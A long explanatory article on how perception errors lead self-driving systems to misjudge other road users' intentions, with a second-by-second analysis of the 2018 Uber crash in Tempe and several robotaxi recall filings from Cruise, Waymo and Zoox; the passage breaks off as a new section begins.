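# How Learned Driving Policies Cope When Perception Errors Make Them Misread Other Road Users' Intentions

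## How a driving system judges what others will do, and how the judgement goes wrong

A self-driving vehicle has to act on what other road users are about to do, but no sensor measures that. Cameras, radar and laser scanners measure where a car, cyclist or pedestrian is and how it has been moving, always with some error. The vehicle's software uses that record to estimate whether a driver will yield or a pedestrian will step off the kerb. A wrong estimate can make the vehicle pull out in front of a car that is not going to stop. It can also make the vehicle brake hard for a car that was never going to cross its path, which endangers anyone driving behind.

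Many current driving systems use a learned policy to choose the vehicle's path or controls. Engineers train the policy on recorded driving or simulated experience instead of writing its rules by hand. The ego vehicle is the vehicle whose decisions are under study, and every other road user is an agent. An agent's intention is what it is about to do. A prediction is the system's estimate of the agent's future path, and a misprediction is a prediction wrong enough to change what the ego vehicle should do. The definition depends on the effect of the error because every prediction is somewhat wrong. A two-metre error about a car driving away down a side street makes no difference to the ego vehicle, but the same error about a car crossing its path can cause a crash.

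### One oncoming car

An ego vehicle is waiting at an intersection to turn left across the oncoming lane, in a country that drives on the right. A car comes towards it at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The driver may carry straight on, slow down to let the ego vehicle go first, or turn off before the two paths meet. In a modular system, perception, prediction and planning are separate parts, and *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie et al., 2025) traces how results pass from one to the next.

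Perception is the software that turns sensor data into a list of objects. A laser scanner (lidar) returns a cloud of points, each with a position and a reflection strength. In detection, a neural network fits a three-dimensional box around the points that seem to belong to one object. Each box gets a score for how likely it is to contain a real object, and the software discards boxes that score below a threshold. Classification gives the box a type. The network may assign 0.8 to car and 0.2 to van, but it usually passes on only the highest-scoring label. Tracking links the box to matching boxes in earlier scans to build a track, which records the object's positions over time. The software uses the track to estimate the object's heading and speed.

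The predictor receives the car's track, the tracks of its neighbours and, in most designs, a map of the lanes. The simplest predictors described in *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assume that the car keeps its present speed and direction. They work over short times on quiet roads but don't account for lanes or other agents. Learned predictors account for both, and they usually output several paths with a probability for each, because the same history can lead to different futures. For the oncoming car, the output might be 0.7 for carrying straight on, 0.2 for slowing to yield and 0.1 for turning off. A predictor that must output a single path tends to average the possibilities, and the average of turning right and going straight is a path that no driver takes. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a standard benchmark, the predictor gets one second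 of history and may output six paths for the next eight seconds.

Most predictors forecast each agent separately. If a pedestrian is about to cross in front of an oncoming car, separate forecasts can show the car driving through the pedestrian. A joint forecast would show the car braking, which would open a gap for the ego vehicle.

The planner compares candidate manoeuvres, here going, creeping forward and waiting, against the predicted paths and picks one. A controller turns the choice into steering and braking, and the process repeats with the next scan, perhaps a tenth of a second later. Learned components score best on the benchmarks for most of these tasks, but some trackers still use hand-written rules, and controllers often use numerical optimisation. A bad manoeuvre by a modular system is therefore not necessarily a learned policy's fault.

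### End-to-end systems and how policies learn

An end-to-end system learns to map sensor data to a planned path. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stresses that such a system can still have distinct components. Some designs, such as the influential UniAD of 2023, keep detection, tracking and prediction as recognisable components and train them together to improve the final plan. These components can pass each other learned numerical features instead of boxes and labels. The features can preserve an uncertain detection, along with its uncertainty, where a threshold would have deleted it, but engineers find them much harder to read.

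Monolithic designs use a single network to turn camera images into a path, and they output no predictions of what other agents will do. If such a network distinguishes an oncoming car that will yield from one that will not, the distinction exists only as a pattern in its internal activations. Engineers who investigate a bad turn therefore have no forecast to compare with what the oncoming car did.

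Most of these policies begin with imitation learning, which Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, write as a supervised problem. The data are N pairs of an observation oᵢ and the expert's action or path yᵢ. Training adjusts the parameters θ to minimise the average loss (1/N) Σ L(yᵢ, π_θ(oᵢ)), where π_θ is the policy and L measures how far its output is from the expert's. At the intersection, this trains the policy to turn when human drivers turned and wait when they waited, whether or not it has learned the right reason. Imitation-trained systems do well on recordings but much worse once they drive. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes this to causal confusion, in which a policy fails to learn which features of the scene call for the expert's action. Small errors also accumulate, because a policy that drifts slightly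 off the expert's line soon meets situations that the expert never got into, and the data contain few examples of recovery.

In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from rewards instead of an expert's example. It tries out behaviour, usually in a simulator, and receives a reward rₜ at each step t. Training raises the expected total Σ γᵗrₜ, where a discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Typical rewards penalise collisions and leaving the road and favour progress and smoothness. In end-to-end driving, developers mostly use reinforcement learning as a second stage, for a policy that can already drive. Yang and colleagues point out that fixed reward rules often fail to capture whether a yield is well timed, which bears directly on intentions. If the simulated drivers always give way in the end, training also fails to teach the policy that some people do not.

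### What perception gets wrong

Perception can fail at any stage of the chain, and each failure distorts the inferred intention differently. The agent in the table is still the oncoming car.

| Perception error | What reaches the predictor | Effect on the inferred intention |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | No track | The system infers no intention, and the road looks free |
| False object | A track with nothing behind it | The system forecasts a path for a phantom and may wait for it |
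| Wrong class | The right place, the wrong type | The predictor applies the habits of another kind of agent |
| Wrong position | A car shifted sideways or along the road | The car seems to be in a turning lane, or farther off than it is |
| Wrong heading | A rotated direction of travel | A car going straight seems to begin a turn |
| Wrong speed | A car that seems slower or faster | A car at steady speed seems to brake in order to yield |
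| Broken track | A short or empty history | Signs of slowing or turning disappear |
| Swapped track | Another agent's history | The car inherits its neighbour's apparent intention |
| Delay | A correct but old picture | Braking or turning shows up late |

An error in a car's measured motion causes a larger position error the further ahead the system predicts. Suppose perception has the car's speed right, at 10 m/s, but its heading wrong by 5 degrees, and the predictor extends the motion in a straight line. After 3 seconds the car has covered 30 m, and its predicted position is 30 × sin 5° ≈ 2.6 m to the side of its true one, compared with 0.9 m after one second. Lanes are commonly 3 to 3.7 m wide, so the error at 3 seconds is most of a lane. The error along the road is only 30 × (1 − cos 5°) ≈ 0.1 m, so nearly all of the error is sideways, the direction that distinguishes a car staying in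 its lane from one leaving it.

A learned predictor with a lane map may pull the predicted path back to a lane centre, which helps if it picks the correct lane. If it picks the neighbouring lane, a measurement error of a few degrees has led it to infer the wrong intention. The tracker's smoothing mostly removes the effect of one bad scan, but not that of a bias lasting a second or more.

Perception errors can make a vehicle brake for an object that doesn't exist or fail to brake for a real one. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) calculated how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake because of single errors in two public datasets. In one recording, a tracker followed a phantom object about 20 m ahead for 19 seconds. The braking required never exceeded 1.6 m/s², which is gentle, but over the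 whole event it would have reduced the vehicle's speed by 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). In another recording, a detector missed a real car in the ego vehicle's lane for about 16 seconds, and the braking needed to avoid it peaked at 2.4 m/s². No planner ran in these tests, so the figures are calculated braking requirements, not observed reactions. Between 65% and 93% of all errors fell below the study's thresholds for criticality, so a raw count of perception errors is a poor guide to danger.

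One error can also cause another. Some systems discard an object's history when its label changes, so a wrong label leads to a broken track. The software in Uber's test vehicle discarded histories in this way before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

Delay is easy to overlook because every output may be correct. In *ADPerf*, Pham, Costa and colleagues (2025) timed object detection in Apollo and Autoware, two industry-grade driving systems, and found that it slows as the number of detected objects rises. Detection is therefore slowest in crowded scenes, where there are the most intentions to judge. A system that runs at ten scans a second drops any scan that takes longer than 100 milliseconds to process. With small changes to the laser data, Pham and colleagues lengthened average detection time by up to 11.5 milliseconds. The share of dropped scans rose by 9%, and the paths a widely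 used predictor produced from the remaining scans deviated significantly.

### Three routes to a bad manoeuvre

Suppose that the ego vehicle turns and the oncoming car hits it. A perception error may have caused a wrong prediction. If the tracker showed the car slowing through 8 m/s when it was holding 10 m/s, a predictor that was working properly would still forecast a yield. Alternatively, perception may have been right and the behaviour novel, meaning rare in or absent from the data used to build the system. For example, the driver may have slowed down, as yielding drivers do, and then accelerated through the gap. A third possibility is that the prediction was right but the policy failed to use it, so the ego vehicle turned even though the forecast gave most of the probability to the car continuing straight on.

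The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better lidar, for example, won't help a predictor forecast behaviour that was missing from its training data. In a modular system, engineers can often locate the fault if they have a recording with hand-checked object positions. If the original forecast was right, the fault lies in planning. If it was wrong, they rerun the predictor with the checked positions. If the new forecast is right, perception was at fault. If it is still wrong, the predictor was at fault, either because the behaviour was new to it or because it forecasts even familiar behaviour poorly. Engineers can't run this test on a monolithic system because it produces no forecast to check.

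The cases can overlap. A tracker that smooths out jumps in position will also smooth out a real swerve, so an unusual manoeuvre may appear late in the predictor's input and look ordinary.

Some policies make little use of information about other vehicles. Guan and colleagues warn that joint training can leave a policy relying on the ego vehicle's speed or route at the expense of what the cameras show. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) altered the internal forecast of a nearby vehicle in three trained models and then decoded the ego vehicle's plan. The plan changed in 113 of 181 cases, so the forecast often affects the plan. In the remaining cases, more than a third of the total, altering the forecast made no visible difference, though some of those plans may have needed no change.

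Novel behaviour causes harm partly by making predicted probabilities less reliable. A predictor is well calibrated if outcomes it gives a 90% probability happen 90% of the time. According to Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, current predictors often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in novel or highly interactive ones, and few studies check calibration. A small error in probability can change the vehicle's decision. Suppose a crash carries a penalty of 1,000 and waiting a penalty of 1, and let p be the probability that the oncoming car yields. Going ahead has an expected penalty of (1 − p) × 1,000, so it is better than waiting only when p exceeds 0.999. If the system estimates p at 0.9995 when the true value is 0.99, it calculates an expected penalty of 0.5 and goes. The true expected penalty is 10, compared with 1 for waiting.

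The two probabilities differ by less than one percentage point, and most people would call either one near-certain. But one driver in 2,000 fails to yield in the first case, compared with one in 100 in the second. The penalties used here are invented, but a larger penalty for a crash would only push the threshold closer to 1. Real driving is more forgiving than a single irrevocable choice, because a vehicle can creep forward, monitor how the other car responds and still stop. A policy trained purely by imitation does not perform this calculation. Its threshold comes from the behaviour of the drivers it copied and is not written explicitly in its code.

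### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares a system's outputs with recorded data, and the outputs never change what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the policy drives and the simulated world responds. *DriveE2E* (2025) compares tests by what controls the other agents and where the ego vehicle's observations come from. In an open-loop test, the recording supplies the agents' movements and the observations. In a typical closed-loop test, software controls the agents and the simulator generates the observations. The *DriveE2E* benchmark is a hybrid in which the ego vehicle drives freely while the other agents replay their recorded paths. A replayed car will not brake for an ego vehicle that turns too early, so such a test cannot show whether the other driver would have compensated for the mistake.

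Open-loop scores differ greatly in how well they predict closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compiles published results for methods with both open-loop and closed-loop scores. Across seven methods, the distance between planned and recorded paths had only a weak and statistically insignificant rank correlation with the closed-loop driving score (−0.36). UniAD had the smallest distance error but the second-worst driving score. An open-loop score that checks the planned path for collisions, road departures and progress had a correlation of 0.90 across eight methods, though this is a small sample and the collision component alone reached only 0.45. The paper also cites an earlier result in which a small network matched the best open-loop results on the nuScenes dataset using only the ego vehicle's own speed and acceleration,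 so a method can achieve a good distance score without any information about other road users.

Part of the gap comes from feedback. *AutoE2E* (2026) describes an imitation-trained policy for Autoware that completed five simulated scenes without a collision but left the road in four of them, within 2.5 to 4.1 seconds of taking over. The developers traced the fault to one input, the vehicle's recent turning rate. In recorded data this input reflects a human's driving, but in closed loop it reflects the policy's own earlier steering, so a slight drift caused more drift.

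When a driving system misreads other drivers' intentions, its reactions can make those drivers harder to predict. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a forecast that keeps changing from one scan to the next makes the ego vehicle brake and release erratically, other drivers hesitate in response, and their hesitation is even harder to predict. Reproducing this effect requires a closed-loop test in which simulated drivers react to the ego vehicle and hesitate the way real drivers do.

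## The Tempe crash of 2018, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the driving system and installed it in a Volvo XC90 SUV. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software tracked her until the crash but never braked for her.

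The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the vehicle's logs from Uber. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), is the main source on the crash and lists how the software classified Herzberg and where it expected her to go at each moment. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, Macrae (2022) reanalyses the crash using 48 public documents and considers it one of the most closely scrutinised failures of an autonomous system.

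### How a class became a predicted path

Uber's system was modular. Lidar, radar and cameras detected objects, and the software put each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It then generated several possible paths for the object from its goal and tracking history. The goal depended on the class. The software generally assigned a vehicle in a travel lane the goal of following that lane in the direction of traffic, and it could assign the same goal to a bicycle in a lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object because it had no basis for predicting where an unknown object was heading. Instead, the software treated the object as static and counted it as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the ego vehicle's path.

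Whenever an object's class changed, the predictor stopped using its tracking history, which was the object's track up to that moment. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes it as, in effect, a brand new object. An object just reclassified from a vehicle to a bicycle had a current position and perhaps a default goal, but no known motion.

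Accounts differ on how the software handled pedestrians away from a crosswalk. McCausland (2019), reporting on documents that the NTSB released before its final report, wrote that the system could classify an object as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. According to the final report, the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk but could still predict a crossing from their observed velocity, provided it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The same report also partly attributes the failure to classify Herzberg correctly to the missing crosswalk, so some ambiguity remains. In both accounts, the software had no goal that matched what she was doing.

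### From first detection to impact

The ego vehicle was heading north in the right-hand of two through lanes. Herzberg walked from the median on the vehicle's left, crossing the area where two left-turn lanes begin and then the left through lane before entering the vehicle's lane. The table summarizes the NTSB's timeline.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class | Predicted path | Response |
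|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left through lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left through lane | None |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left through lane | None |
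| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the ego vehicle's path | Plans to steer round her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Along the ego vehicle's own lane | Detects an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Along the ego vehicle's own lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | The safety operator takes the wheel |

From 1.5 seconds before impact, the vehicle was slowing for a right turn on its route, not reacting to Herzberg. The software had made the plan to slow 3.6 seconds before impact.

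The two wrong forecasts have different causes. Up to 1.5 seconds before impact, the predictor forecast "static" each time the class had just changed, because it had no earlier positions to use. It also forecast "static" whenever the class was "other". The change to bicycle at 1.2 seconds was an exception, because the software gave the object a goal immediately. Once a class had lasted long enough to build up some history, the predictor combined that history with the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle, which was to follow its lane, and forecast "along the left through lane".

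The timeline suggests that the goals the software assigned to Herzberg did at least as much damage as the lost history, which coverage of the crash tends to emphasize. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software continuously classified her as a bicycle. She crossed the 13.6-foot (4.1 m) left lane in 2.4 seconds, a walking speed of about 1.7 m/s, so she moved nearly two metres sideways in that time. Yet the software still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The NTSB cautions that path prediction drew on many factors beyond those in its table, so the effect of the goals is an inference from the outputs. Still, it is doubtful that keeping the history would have been enough without a goal that allowed for crossing.

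The forecast 1.5 seconds before impact did a different kind of harm. The software now treated Herzberg as a static object partly in the car's lane, and it planned to pass her on the right, the direction she was walking. The plan lasted two more readings, then failed because she had moved into the space the car needed to pass.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had reclassified the pedestrian as a bicycle and predicted that she would ride along the ego vehicle's lane, where she was now standing. It detected the coming collision only because she was already in that lane, and it never predicted that she would walk across.

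### How much road was left

The NTSB puts the gap at first detection at about 350 feet (107 m), close to the 111 m a vehicle covers in 5.6 seconds at a steady 44.3 mph (19.8 m/s). Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s². The distance needed to stop from speed v at a constant deceleration a is v²/2a, so from 45 mph (20.1 m/s) the ego vehicle needed 20.1² / 14 ≈ 29 m, less than a third of the gap at first detection.

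That figure assumes the brakes reach full strength instantly. Uber also limited jerk, the rate at which deceleration can change, to 5 m/s³. Building up to 7 m/s² would therefore take 1.4 seconds, during which the vehicle would cover about 26 m, and the whole stop would take about 42 m. In the next table, the remaining distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds come from the NTSB, and the other distances are calculated from the recorded speeds.

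| Seconds before impact | Road left | Stop with 7 m/s² at once | Stop within the jerk limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | 28 m | 41 m |
| 3.9 | 74 m | 29 m | 42 m |
| 2.5 | 48 m | 28 m | 42 m |
| 1.5 | 28 m | 27 m | 41 m |
| 1.2 | 22 m | 27 m | 40 m |

The last of these moments at which the software could have stopped the vehicle within its own limits was 2.5 seconds before impact. By the time it detected an emergency, it had 22 m of road and needed 40 m to stop. The vehicle could brake harder than the software allowed. Tempe police calculated that it could average 0.92 g (9.0 m/s²) on that road surface, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 m from 43.2 mph. That is barely less than the 22 m available and leaves no margin for the time brakes take to engage.

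Slowing down without stopping would have been enough to avoid the collision, though. Macrae cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet (0.64 m) to get clear of the vehicle, which would have taken about 0.4 seconds at her pace. If the software had braked gently, at 2 m/s², from 3.9 seconds before impact, the ego vehicle would have reached the crossing point about a second later, and she would have been more than a metre clear of its path. A forecast giving even a modest probability to her crossing could have justified that much braking, but the software's actual forecasts did not call for slowing down.

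### One second without braking

Uber's software classified a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take more than 7 m/s² of deceleration or more than 5 m/s³ of jerk. It then withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety operator could take over during that second, but the software gave no alert when it began.

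Uber told the NTSB that it had added the one-second delay because a system still in development sometimes detects hazards that aren't there, and the company did not want the vehicle to make extreme manoeuvres in response. The NTSB accepted that a momentary delay could be reasonable from a technical point of view, but objected to combining it with what the software did next. If the hazard was still there after a second and braking within the limits could prevent the collision, the software braked. If braking within the limits could no longer prevent it, the software sounded an alert and slowed the vehicle only gradually. It would not brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

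The effect of the lost second depends on which other limits stay in place. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² immediately, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have reached Herzberg's position at about 18 mph instead of 39, and late enough that she might just have got clear. With the jerk limit still in force, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, so removing the suppression alone would have achieved little. Some people still repeat an earlier account from the NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, which put the detection of the emergency at 1.3 seconds before impact and the braking threshold at 6.5 m/s², and relayed Uber's statement that emergency braking was not enabled at all under computer control.

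The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's installation switched it off whenever the self-driving system was active, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system working, in 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. Braking began 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 variations, it slowed the car enough for her to walk clear of its path, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and was testing its own product, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, got a similar result on a closed course with a real XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

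The last safeguard was the safety operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. The statement of probable cause does not mention the wrong forecasts. The agency considered such errors to be expected in a developmental system and thought Uber should have had other safeguards against them.

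### Uber's changes and its re-simulation

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 with different software. The predictor now kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk intended to cross the road. Uber dropped the one-second suppression, allowed emergency braking even when it could only reduce the force of an impact, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. At the new limit, the brakes reach 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds, which cuts the distance needed to stop at 45 mph from about 42 m to about 32 m. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and each test vehicle carried two people.

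When the NTSB asked how the new software would have handled the crash, Uber ran a September 2018 version on the sensor data from that night. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber said that the software correctly classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the vehicle's path. It would have started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, with over 70 m of road left, so the conclusion that it would have stopped in time doesn't depend on fine details of the simulation.

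The cause of the improvement is much less certain. Uber ran the test itself, and the September version contained changes besides those listed above, so the result can't show how much each change contributed. In particular, the new rule about keeping history doesn't obviously explain why the classifier recognised early on a pedestrian it had previously missed. If the new software classified her as a pedestrian at 4.5 seconds and didn't change that classification, the retained history would have made little difference. To find out whether the history rule alone would have saved Herzberg, Uber would have had to rerun the old software with only that rule changed and the unstable classifications left in place. Testing the effect of the crossing goal would have required a separate run.

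The evidence on false alarms has a similar gap. Uber told the NTSB that hard braking for false emergencies had not increased after it removed the suppression, but it had also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph and was driving a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. A vehicle at 25 mph needs about a third of the stopping distance it needs at 45 mph, so it has more time to check a doubtful detection before it has to brake hard. It remains unclear whether the original fear was justified at 45 mph.

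### What the crash is evidence for

The Tempe record is strong evidence that an unstable classification can lead to a wrong forecast and then a late response. It documents and times each step, and Uber's logs showed no sensor or system failure during the trip. By the test for locating faults in a modular system, perception failed first, since it never classified the pedestrian correctly. The predictor then made the error worse because it needed a stable class to work properly and discarded her steady movement to the right, the one kind of information that was useful whatever she was.

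The software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, as she did. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met such pedestrians, and their training included these encounters. The NTSB concluded that the company should have anticipated the risk.

Uber's system used machine-learned components to detect and classify objects and to predict their paths, according to *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024). But engineers chose the rules that the NTSB describes: the goals for each class, the treatment of "other" objects, the discarding of history and the suppression of braking. The crash should therefore not be read as the failure of a learned driving policy. Engineers could rewrite those rules within months, whereas a policy trained from data has no such list to inspect. A trained policy may still have the same weakness if its training examples contain few people crossing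 mid-block, or if it receives only the top-scoring class, which is why some training methods carry the uncertainty about class forward. Losing track of a person is also not unique to Uber's design. In a later crash, a Cruise robotaxi behaved as if it had lost track of a pedestrian who was close by, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

The crash is almost no evidence of how often the software changed an object's class and lost its history. Uber's vehicles had driven that test route about 50,000 times, and the company's records list 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, 33 of which involved another vehicle hitting the test vehicle. Those figures count collisions, so they leave out the times when the error had no consequences because the object was parked or far away, or because an attentive operator took over. The legal analysis *Fast or Accurate?* (2022) likewise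 warns against generalising from this crash to all accidents with automated vehicles. Estimating the rate would require the same second-by-second record for a large sample of ordinary drives, including all those in which nothing happened.

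## What robotaxi recall filings disclose

Few later incidents have a public record as detailed as Tempe's. For many of them, the best first-hand account is a recall filing, a short report that a company must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) once it decides that its product has a safety defect. NHTSA regulates vehicle safety in the United States, while the NTSB investigates crashes and makes recommendations. Robotaxi companies own their fleets, so a recall doesn't require anyone to take a car to a dealer. In the six recalls that matter most here, the company had already installed new software on the affected vehicles when it filed.

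The six filings come from Cruise (then a General Motors subsidiary), Waymo (owned by Alphabet) and Zoox (owned by Amazon). Each company attributes crashes or traffic violations at least partly to its software misjudging another road user. No company says which parts of its software are learned, so the filings are evidence about driving systems in general rather than learned policies.

### A speeding car in a right-turn lane

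On 3 June 2022, a driverless Cruise vehicle was turning left across oncoming traffic. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), a car was approaching at about 40 mph in a lane reserved for buses and right turns, where the speed limit was 25 mph. The software predicted that the car would turn right, directly into the Cruise vehicle's path. The reflexive planner, a safety feature, braked hard to avoid a frontal collision, and the vehicle stopped partway through its turn. The other driver then left the turning lane, went straight on and hit the Cruise vehicle's right rear side.

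The software treated the lane as evidence of the driver's intention. That is usually reasonable, since most drivers in a right-turn lane turn right, but the car's speed suggested that this driver would not. Tyres that can hold 0.9 g allow a top speed of about 10 m/s (23 mph) on a curve with a 12-metre radius, which is plausible for a city corner. A driver doing 40 mph would have had to brake hard before turning. Cruise does not state how far away the car was when the software made its forecast, or whether the car was slowing down, so it is hard to judge how much weight the software should have given to its speed.

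Cruise defended the decision to brake, telling NHTSA that the vehicle had to choose between two risks and took the one with less potential for a serious collision. The argument has some force. Let q be the probability that the oncoming car turns right. Driving on risks a frontal collision if the car turns, and braking risks a blow to the rear side if it doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that the frontal collision does four times as much harm. Braking is then the better choice whenever 4q is greater than 1 − q, or q is above 0.2. With any similar factor, braking would be the better choice even if the turn were only fairly likely.

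The claim that the vehicle had only two options is weak, because Cruise states in the same filing that its updated software would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. The older software missed this better option, either because its forecast was too poor to reveal it or because its planner failed to find it. Cruise's description of the risk covers both possibilities: the vehicle may have neither predicted the sudden change of path correctly nor reacted to it enough.

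Cruise does not report that NHTSA rebutted this argument. The agency suggested that a recall notice was the proper way to inform the public, and Cruise agreed "in deference to the agency's position". The police had found the other driver most at fault, for speeding in the turning lane, but a driving system still has to cope with people who break the rules.

Cruise stopped its vehicles from making such left turns and reduced the area they served until it had new software. Cruise describes the remedy only as better prediction in various conditions, including ones like these. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), it listed the cause of the defect as "not reported".

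### A pickup at an angle and a half-hidden bus

In two other cases, the software misread a road user because of its physical form. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the pickup's odd position to the wheels on its rearmost axle, which were turned well to one side. These were presumably its steered front wheels, since it was facing backwards. They held the pickup at a constant angle to the tow truck, so it did not follow directly behind. The tow truck was improperly driving straight in a shared turning lane, and the pickup stuck out into the travel lane on the right.

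A Waymo vehicle came up from behind in that travel lane, and its front left corner hit the pickup. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody.

Waymo blames an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion but does not give the predicted path. Vehicles almost always move in the direction they face, and towed vehicles almost always follow directly behind the vehicle towing them, but this pickup did neither. A model that relied on the second pattern would predict the pickup swinging in behind the tow truck and clearing the lane. That would explain why the Waymo vehicles kept going, though it is only a guess.

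The second collision illustrates a risk particular to fleets. Two robotaxis running the same software are likely to make the same mistake when they meet the same strange object, whereas human drivers make largely independent judgements, so a second driver may well cope where the first did not. The two collisions therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence of how often the software fails.

Waymo began installing a correction nine days after the collisions. It discussed the collisions with NHTSA on five dates before deciding to file, and stressed throughout that the configuration was rare and the contacts mild. It says it considered "points raised by NHTSA" but does not disclose what they were.

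On 23 March 2023, an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a pivot, pulled out from a stop in San Francisco ahead of a driverless Cruise vehicle. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software detected both sections at first, but the rear section hid the front one as the bus moved into the lane. When the bus then slowed down, the software treated the hidden front as still moving forward and predicted that the rear would follow. The vehicle therefore braked too late and ran into the back of the bus.

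The software relied on an assumption about the hidden front half of the bus over the motion of the visible rear half. Remembering hidden objects is normally good practice, because a system that forgot every pedestrian who walked behind a van would be dangerous. In Tempe, Uber's software did harm by discarding what it had already recorded. But an estimate of a hidden object becomes less reliable the longer the object stays out of sight. Since the two halves of a bus are joined, the software should have used the rear's slowing to correct its estimate for the front.

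Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, and installed a correction two days after the crash. Cruise did not disclose what it changed, but two days is very little time to retrain and check a large neural network, so the correction may have been a narrow rule or a return to older code. In its attachment to the form, *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise calls the crash anomalous and presents the filing as voluntary.

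### A car that crept forward and stopped

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring no one. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a car that edges out of a driveway at right angles to the road and then stops, as drivers often do to get a better view. The robotaxi's software may make an "inaccurately confident" prediction that the car will continue into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi plans its path around that prediction and cannot respond in time when the car stays where it is.

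Zoox does not describe the path its vehicle took. The robotaxi may have steered to pass behind a car it predicted would keep moving, which would have pointed it at the spot where the car stopped.

The phrase "inaccurately confident" suggests that the fault lay in the probability the software assigned, not only in the path it predicted. It was plausible that the car would pull out, because creeping drivers often do. Suppose the software had given pulling out a probability of 60% and stopping 40%. A planner that uses probabilities would then have had good reason to slow down until the driver's intention became clear. At 99% to 1%, the same planner could do almost nothing to prepare for the car stopping. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues describe this kind of miscalibration in unfamiliar and highly interactive scenes.

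Zoox's simulations reproduced the problem only at speeds above 40 mph. Zoox's wording does not make clear whether the prediction itself gets worse at speed or the vehicle has too little room to correct it. Lack of room could be enough to explain the result, because stopping distances are much shorter at low speed. A vehicle on a slow street might stop late but in time after the same wrong forecast that would cause a crash at higher speed. Zoox applied this threshold after briefly pausing all its driverless vehicles, letting them return to areas with maximum speeds below 40 mph a week before it had new software on every vehicle.

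### Braking for a collision that was not coming

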